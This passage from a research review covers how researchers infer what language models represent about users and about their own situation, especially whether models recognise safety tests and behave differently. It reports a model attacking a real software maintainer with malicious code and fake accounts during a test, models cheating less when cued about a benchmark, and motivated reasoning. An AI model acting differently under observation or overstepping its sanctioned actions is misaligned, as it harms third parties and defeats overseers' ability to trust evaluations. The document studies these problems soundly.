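Li and colleagues compared the claims with what the assistants had been given to remember, across four sets of tasks and three memory systems. They scored each method by F1, which is high only if the method's claims are mostly right and cover most of the stored information. UMPeek scored 0.619 with up to 16 follow-up requests, and the best of seven other methods scored 0.100. Most of UMPeek's advantage came from how it chose its requests. On a smaller sample, it scored 0.651, while a version that asked roughly as many questions in a fixed order scored 0.281.

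They also tested three commercial memory services, with 20 stored facts for each and a limit of three requests. UMPeek's average score was 0.500, against 0.180 for the next best method. The result shows that the approach can work on real services, but it is only a rough guide to how often it would, because each invented user had one relevant fact on file.

These scores are not comparable with a probe's accuracy. A stored note that the user is vegetarian is already in words, and the assistant consults it to make decisions, whereas an inference inside a language model may be vague, last for only one conversation and never affect a visible choice. A probe might recover information that makes no difference to behaviour, which behavioural methods can't do. But a claim that UMPeek recovers comes with examples of the choices it seems to explain, and a probe's reading has no such examples until someone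 tries steering.

### How models keep track of what people believe

Besides facts about a person such as age, income and diet, researchers have studied whether models represent what someone thinks, mostly using characters in stories. Anthropic notes on its Alignment Science Blog that a model has to take account of characters' beliefs and desires to predict how a story will continue.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., 2025) describes one way that models track what characters believe. In stories like Sally and Anne's, the model links each character to an object and to the state the character saw it in. When a question about the character comes up, the model looks back and retrieves the matching link, so it does not have to keep an up-to-date summary of everyone's beliefs as it reads.

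*(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025) tests whether something similar happens with the person in the conversation. The experiment used 121 claims that people are often wrong about, such as whether the Great Wall of China is visible from space. GPT-5-mini played a user who thought a claim was true, thought it was false or was unsure. The user hinted at this view in the first message, talked about something else for three to six turns, then returned to the subject with a neutral question. Two sets of probes read the activations of a small model, Qwen3-8B, at the end of that question. One set predicted whether the claim was true, and the other predicted what the user thought of it. The table gives their accuracy on claims held out of training, with a word-counting classifier for comparison.

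| What the probe predicted | When tested | Probe | Wording only |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's belief | After the first message | 93.1% | 86.4% |
| User's belief | After the change of subject | 81.7% | 57.9% |
| Truth of the claim | After the first message | 80.2% | 58.8% |
| Truth of the claim | After the change of subject | 78.3% | 54.5% |

Immediately after the first message, the probe for the user's belief was only slightly better than word counting, as we would expect from Garg's results. After the change of subject, it led by almost 24 points. The experiment also blocked the model from drawing on the user's first message when it processed the end of the last one. Accuracy for the user's belief then fell to between 38% and 40%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three options, while accuracy for the truth of the claim stayed above 80%.

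The model therefore seems to go back to the first message when it needs to, much as in the stories. But the block cut off many routes at once, so the model could also have kept a lasting record that the probes couldn't read without those routes. The two results do show that the model's information about the claim was at least partly separate from its information about the user.

An assistant could use such a pair of readings to spot misconceptions, where one probe indicates that a claim is false and the other that the user believes it. With the accuracies in the table, both readings would be right about 64% of the time if their errors were independent (0.783 × 0.817). However, steering the model by changing its activations along the direction for the user's belief had no reliable effect on its answers. The direction also differed greatly from one claim to another, so the probes may not have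 found a general representation of what the user believes.

### What the user knows

The Great Wall experiment comes closer to measuring knowledge than the others, but GPT-5-mini was following instructions to sound as if it held a belief. The labels also record only what the user thinks, so a user who was right by luck would get the same label as one who knew. The probes learned to predict the belief assigned to the user, and nobody checked whether Qwen itself had inferred that belief. Choi and colleagues drew the same distinction between assigned and inferred attributes for gender.

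Holmov and colleagues' method could in principle cover knowledge. Their definition of a user attribute includes technical proficiency and knowledge of a particular fact, and one of their reasons for studying user models is that an AI system might give wrong answers to people who are unlikely to check them. But their tests on attributes outside the training set were about things like gender, country, occupation and religion. They come closest to knowledge with questions about whether the user went to university and how sophisticated her reasoning is. If a law professor and a plumber both asked about a leaking boiler, the answers to those two questions wouldn't identify which of them knows how to fix it.

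For a direct test, researchers would first measure people's knowledge, as Kostric and colleagues did before their shopping conversations. The researchers could then determine a model's estimate of each person's expertise and compare it with both the probe's reading and the person's test score. None of the experiments described here did this with real users.

Such a test might find that the user's messages gave the model little evidence of expertise. Kostric and colleagues' programs found little in what shoppers wrote. Garg cites a general result that a model's activations can't contain more information about something than the input the model received. If the shoppers' messages did contain little evidence of expertise, a probe of a model that had read them could show only what the model had guessed about it.

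## Inferring what an AI model knows about its own situation

Researchers also try to find out what a language model has worked out about itself. A model's situational awareness includes knowing whether it can reach the internet and whether a real person will read its answers. It also includes evaluation awareness, which means recognising that somebody is testing the model rather than using it.

Developers test models to predict how they will behave after release, and the prediction can fail if a model recognises the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. If a model thinks its surroundings are simulated, it may do things it wouldn't do when people could get hurt, and the test will make it look more dangerous than it is. If it thinks somebody is testing its alignment (whether it reliably acts as intended),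 it may behave better than usual and look safer than it is.

Recognising a test does not undermine the results if the model behaves the same way regardless. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this consistency evaluation invariance. An observer therefore has to find out both whether the model recognises tests and whether recognising them changes its behaviour.

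### Asking models to spot a test

In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, a set of questions testing what models know about themselves and their circumstances. One part has 400 questions on whether a model can tell that its developers are currently overseeing it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) later reused this part.

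In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports that leading models reached an AUC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing.

Nayan and colleagues repeated the exercise on 500 chat transcripts with 37 open-weight models, and 24 of them did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans. Training a model to follow instructions raised its AUC by 0.05 to 0.17, while making a model ten times larger raised it by about 0.07.

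The researchers in these experiments know where each transcript came from, so they can check whether the model classifies it correctly. But a model that can classify transcripts on request may not think about the matter while working on a task. In simulated hacking challenges that Järviniemi and colleagues set for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, the model raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When they asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers. As with questions put to pilots and drivers, the question may have brought out something the model had already recognised, or prompted it to consider the matter for the first time.

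### What models say without being asked

Some system cards, the reports that developers publish on new models, describe how often a model remarks that it is being tested. Such remarks have made some safety tests unusable. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation of why it withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests put the model in extreme situations, such as one where it could blackmail somebody, and the model often said that it recognised a test. Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised many tests without saying so, because the set only varied three scenarios.

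When an AI model remarks on being tested, that is fairly strong evidence that it suspects a test, but its silence is only weak evidence that it doesn't. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures for comparing the model's remarks with readings of its activations. The table shows whether the remarks or the readings suggested awareness on each turn of a set of behavioural tests.

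| Evidence of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Activations unclear | 9.4% |
| Activations only | 6.5% |
| Remark only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

The activations clearly suggested awareness in 6.8% of turns, but the model mentioned a test in only about one in 23 of those. The model mentioned a test in 1.1% of all turns, and in most of these (0.8 percentage points) the activations did not clearly suggest awareness. The two measures coincided about four times as often as they would by chance, but neither is a reliable check on the other.

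Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, reports that remarks about being tested were significantly more common than in earlier models. The model's activations also seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use, but the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

### Telling a model that its target is real

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested Claude Mythos 5 in a cybersecurity exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, who decides what code goes in, to accept it. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and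 that the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

The model's written reasoning is ambiguous evidence of what it knew. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's judgement that GitHub, the website hosting the project, was probably "genuinely real". Yet the model seems to have concluded that the developers there were part of the exercise. AISI said in August that it was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people (quoted by Willison).

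The model's error is easier to understand in some other incidents that Anthropic investigated. Claude's instructions in those incidents described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Nobody had similarly misinformed Mythos 5 about the maintainer.

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI replayed the incident. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 additions suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue, with a program imitating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

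After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The summary could therefore change the model's behaviour, but facts about the maintainer had not been enough.

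Language models in Gu and colleagues' experiment showed a similar gap when they said that Mary didn't know about the mould but predicted that she would report it. In the AISI replay, six of the seven models often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. The size of the gap depended on the question, and only three models showed a clear gap when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

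The models may have known that they were attacking a real person and carried on, or they may have had the relevant facts but not drawn the conclusion until somebody asked. The second explanation has some support, because models considered possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached whatever conclusion allowed it to continue the task. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants that the project's maintainer was an AI agent. A human developer who used such assistants would have the same file, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the file is not evidence for either conclusion. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid justification, and all the examples they observed favoured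 the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 produced more invalid justifications than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain them.

The maintainer in the replay was simulated, so a model that said so was right. But if its only reason was the file of instructions, it was right by luck, so the researchers assessed the models' reasons as well as their conclusions. A model might also have noticed a genuine sign of the simulation and not mentioned it. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it suspected a simulation too often.

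The researchers also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to identify the scenarios as alignment tests, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment rather than from recognising the test.

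### Reading awareness from activations

An observer with access to a model's activations can look for signs that it recognises a test even if it doesn't say so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models this way in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They used 16 pairs of prompts, with each pair presenting the same task once as real use and once as a test. For each pair, they subtracted the activations for the test version from those for the real-use version. They then averaged the differences to get the weights of a linear probe. A low score on the probe means that a prompt's activations resemble those for a test.

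They used these scores to distinguish real requests to chatbots from questions in a published honesty test. At the best layer, the AUC was above 0.7 for all six models, though at some layers it was below chance.

The researchers then checked whether the models mentioned a test more often when their activations looked more test-like. Another language model rated 3,000 answers from each model on a scale from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (changing strategy because of the test). At least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0. The correlation between these scores and the activation measure never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction.

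This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems. All the prompts came from the honesty test, so the comparison could show only whether some test questions looked more test-like than others. Also, so few answers scored above 0 that the correlation was bound to be low. If 5% of answers mention a test, and they are exactly the 5% with the most test-like activations, the correlation is still only about 0.38.

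Heidari and colleagues also steered four of the models. Pushing the activations towards the test side raised the average rating by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The results for Qwen3-32B were irregular, and it sometimes returned no answer. The direction can therefore influence what some models say about being tested. But the direction came partly from prompts that mentioned evaluators, so steering may have made the models more likely to talk about evaluation without making them believe they were being evaluated.

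According to cheema, Anthropic assesses its own models by having an investigator with tools for reading activations review each transcript, which a judge then scores from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a particular choice it made. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. Saying that awareness shaped a choice implies that the model would have chosen differently without it, which a transcript can't show.

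### The case that it is mostly format

Published tests often use multiple-choice questions or neatly worded arithmetic problems, while people send chatbots looser requests. A probe trained to separate the two could learn to recognise the format without detecting whether a prompt is a test. Devbunova checked this with four sets of prompts that varied purpose and format separately. A language model produced one set by rewriting everyday requests as test questions. The table gives the percentage of each set that each of two probes classified as tests from Llama-3.1-8B's activations.

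| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in the usual format | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Conversational prompts from a test | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Everyday requests as people wrote them | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Everyday requests rewritten as test questions | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe was trained only on the usual test questions and the unaltered everyday requests, as in much earlier research. It classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, but none of the conversational prompts. Making everyday requests more formal without changing their layout had almost no effect. High accuracy on ordinary test questions is therefore poor evidence that this kind of probe detects evaluation awareness.

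The paired probe was trained on all four sets, so format no longer predicted the answer, and its error rate on rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. Devbunova concludes that the probe had learned to recognise the context. But its training data included rewritten requests, and its test prompts came from the same four sets. The conversational prompts were the opening lines of dialogues from a published test, and a reader who saw only one of those lines would have little reason to suspect a test. The probe identified all of them, probably because it had learned what lines from that collection look like.

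Models' own judgements also depend on format. Nayan and colleagues found that the best open-weight model reached an AUC of only 0.622 on Devbunova's prompts. Gemma-2-9B's AUC fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508 on these prompts, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 0.644 to 0.491, so both did about as well as guessing.

The best reply to the format argument comes from another of their experiments, in which they reworded the questions about developers' oversight. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on the original wording still scored at least 0.98 on reworded questions it had not seen, so whatever it detected persisted after the rewording. However, rewording a question usually leaves its subject unchanged, so a probe that relied on the subject would also score well. Comparing the probe with a simple word counter, as in Garg's method from the previous section,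 would help to check this.

Heidari and colleagues also reply that the two prompts in each of their pairs matched in style, length and topic. Format is therefore unlikely to explain the direction they found. Format could still affect the scores, because the real requests and test questions they scored with that direction differed in topic, style and length.

Sensitivity to format may also be part of evaluation awareness. If most multiple-choice questions that reach a model come from tests, their layout is good evidence of a test, and a model could use it as a person could. How a model recognises tests matters most to someone trying to make one realistic. If the model responds only to layout, changing the layout should be enough, but if it considers whether the situation makes sense, the test would need a more convincing scenario.

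### Changing the cue or the activations

Researchers can test whether a model's awareness of its situation affects its conduct by giving it the same task with and without a cue. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that offered a way to cheat. The cue was a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Adding the line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, while cheating by Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%.

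The author calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single line in a single task. They are evidence that Fable 5.2's behaviour can depend on whether it is told about a test. They do not show whether it recognised the test in the runs without the line, where it still cheated about a third of the time.

Nayan and colleagues tested how several cues affected the responses of 35 open-weight models to 200 harmful requests. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Telling them that a grader would assess the response reduced this to 13.2%, as we would expect if models behave better in tests. But telling them that the situation was real reduced it further, to 12.2%. Both cues may simply have made the models more cautious. Describing the situation as hypothetical raised compliance in some models, including by 30.1 percentage points in Qwen2-7B.

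Nayan and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B at three layers. Steering it towards the test side increased its compliance with harmful requests by about 7.5 percentage points, and steering it towards real use reduced compliance by about the same amount. Steering in random directions had no such effect. Developers usually worry about the reverse, a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

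In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) used probes to distinguish "Your answer will be scored for correctness" from "A friend is asking you this casually" with 71% to 100% accuracy in five models. This accuracy is not surprising, because the wording alone would identify the prompts. But steering two of the models towards the scored version unexpectedly made their answers more informal. In the largest Qwen models, probes could also read the expertise of the person the model was writing for almost perfectly. Steering this representation made almost no difference to the answers, so a model can represent how much its reader knows without that having much effect on what it writes.

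Researchers who try to suppress a model's awareness of being tested need to check more than what it says. Hua recounts that Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it less often mentioned being tested. The model may have suspected tests less often, or it may only have mentioned its suspicions less often.

One way to know what a model is aware of is to train that awareness into it. Devbunova describes work by Hua, Andrew Qin and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then found a direction in its activations whose removal suppressed this behaviour. This showed that steering can work on a distinction researchers have trained into a model, but one that a model picked up in ordinary training may be harder to isolate.

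### Several abilities under one name

If all these measures detected the same thing, a model that scored high on one should usually score high on the others. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures across 32 to 36 models, including how well each model identified test transcripts, how well a probe identified them from the model's activations, and how much the model's answers changed with rewording. Only one of the 15 pairwise correlations was statistically significant. Models' success at identifying test transcripts had a correlation of −0.11 with the probe's accuracy and −0.18 with performance on Devbunova's prompts.

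They conclude that evaluation awareness is at least three largely separate things. Noise in the measures could also explain some of the low correlations. Thirteen of the 37 models did no better than chance at identifying transcripts, and score differences between models that are all guessing are random, so they shouldn't correlate with the other measures. The study covered open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the measures might agree better in today's leading systems. Still, a low score on one measure doesn't imply a low score on the others.

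The exception was that models better at identifying test transcripts changed their behaviour less when the framing of harmful requests changed. The correlation in this group of models was −0.79, or −0.77 after controlling for model size. Fable 5.2 may be different, since it responded to the cue much more than its predecessor did.

### Facts that a model knows and does not state

A model may also fail to state ordinary facts that its activations contain. In 2025, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues proposed a way to measure this. They pair each right answer to a question with each wrong one, and define the model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer ranks higher. They calculate this share twice, once ranking answers by how likely the model is to produce them and once by a probe's reading of its activations. If the share is higher with the probe, the difference is hidden knowledge.

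Suppose a question has two right answers and three wrong ones, which makes six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If the model's output probabilities rank the right answer higher in three pairs, its outward knowledge is 0.5. If the probe ranks the right answer higher in all six, the model's internal knowledge is 1. In three open-weight models, Gekhman and colleagues found that internal knowledge was 40% higher than outward knowledge on average. For some questions, the probe ranked every right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts.

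Here the ground truth is the fact itself, which researchers can look up. But the probe was trained on answers already marked right or wrong, which the model did not have. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the model could use the same information when answering. Christiano and colleagues' problem of getting a system to report what it knows would be even harder, because people could not mark the most important answers as right or wrong.

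Nayan and colleagues report a similar gap for situational awareness. In nearly all their models, a probe distinguished tests from real use better than the model's own answers did. However, they scored the probe on the questions about oversight and the models on chat transcripts, so part of the gap could be because one set was harder than the other.

### Whether models can report their own states

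Asking a model about its internal states would be simpler than inferring them from its behaviour, if its reports were accurate. Their accuracy is usually hard to check because nobody knows the right answer. A model that says it suspects it is being tested may be describing a state it is in, or writing what a person would plausibly write in its position.

Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes a test that Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, devised in 2025. Lindsey injected "thoughts" into models by changing their activations, then checked whether the models could tell. Because he had chosen what to inject, he knew what an accurate report would contain. The models could at least sometimes detect and describe the injections. Heidari and colleagues cite a related 2026 finding by Fornasiere and colleagues that language models recognise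 random noise added to their activations.

If a researcher pushes a model's activations towards the idea of the sea, the model will probably start writing about the sea whether or not it can detect anything unusual, so naming the injected thought is not enough to show introspection. A report of an intrusion is better evidence if it comes before the model has written anything about the sea, because the model can't then have inferred the intrusion from its own words. The model must also report no intrusion when nothing has been injected, because a model that always reported an intrusion would be correct in every trial with an injection.

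Even a model that passed such a test might report its other states unreliably. An injected thought is an artificial disturbance, and may be easier to notice than a suspicion that arises during a task. A model might also notice such a suspicion and not report it. When a model denies having suspected it was being tested, an observer still needs other evidence, such as how its behaviour changes when the cues that suggest a test change.
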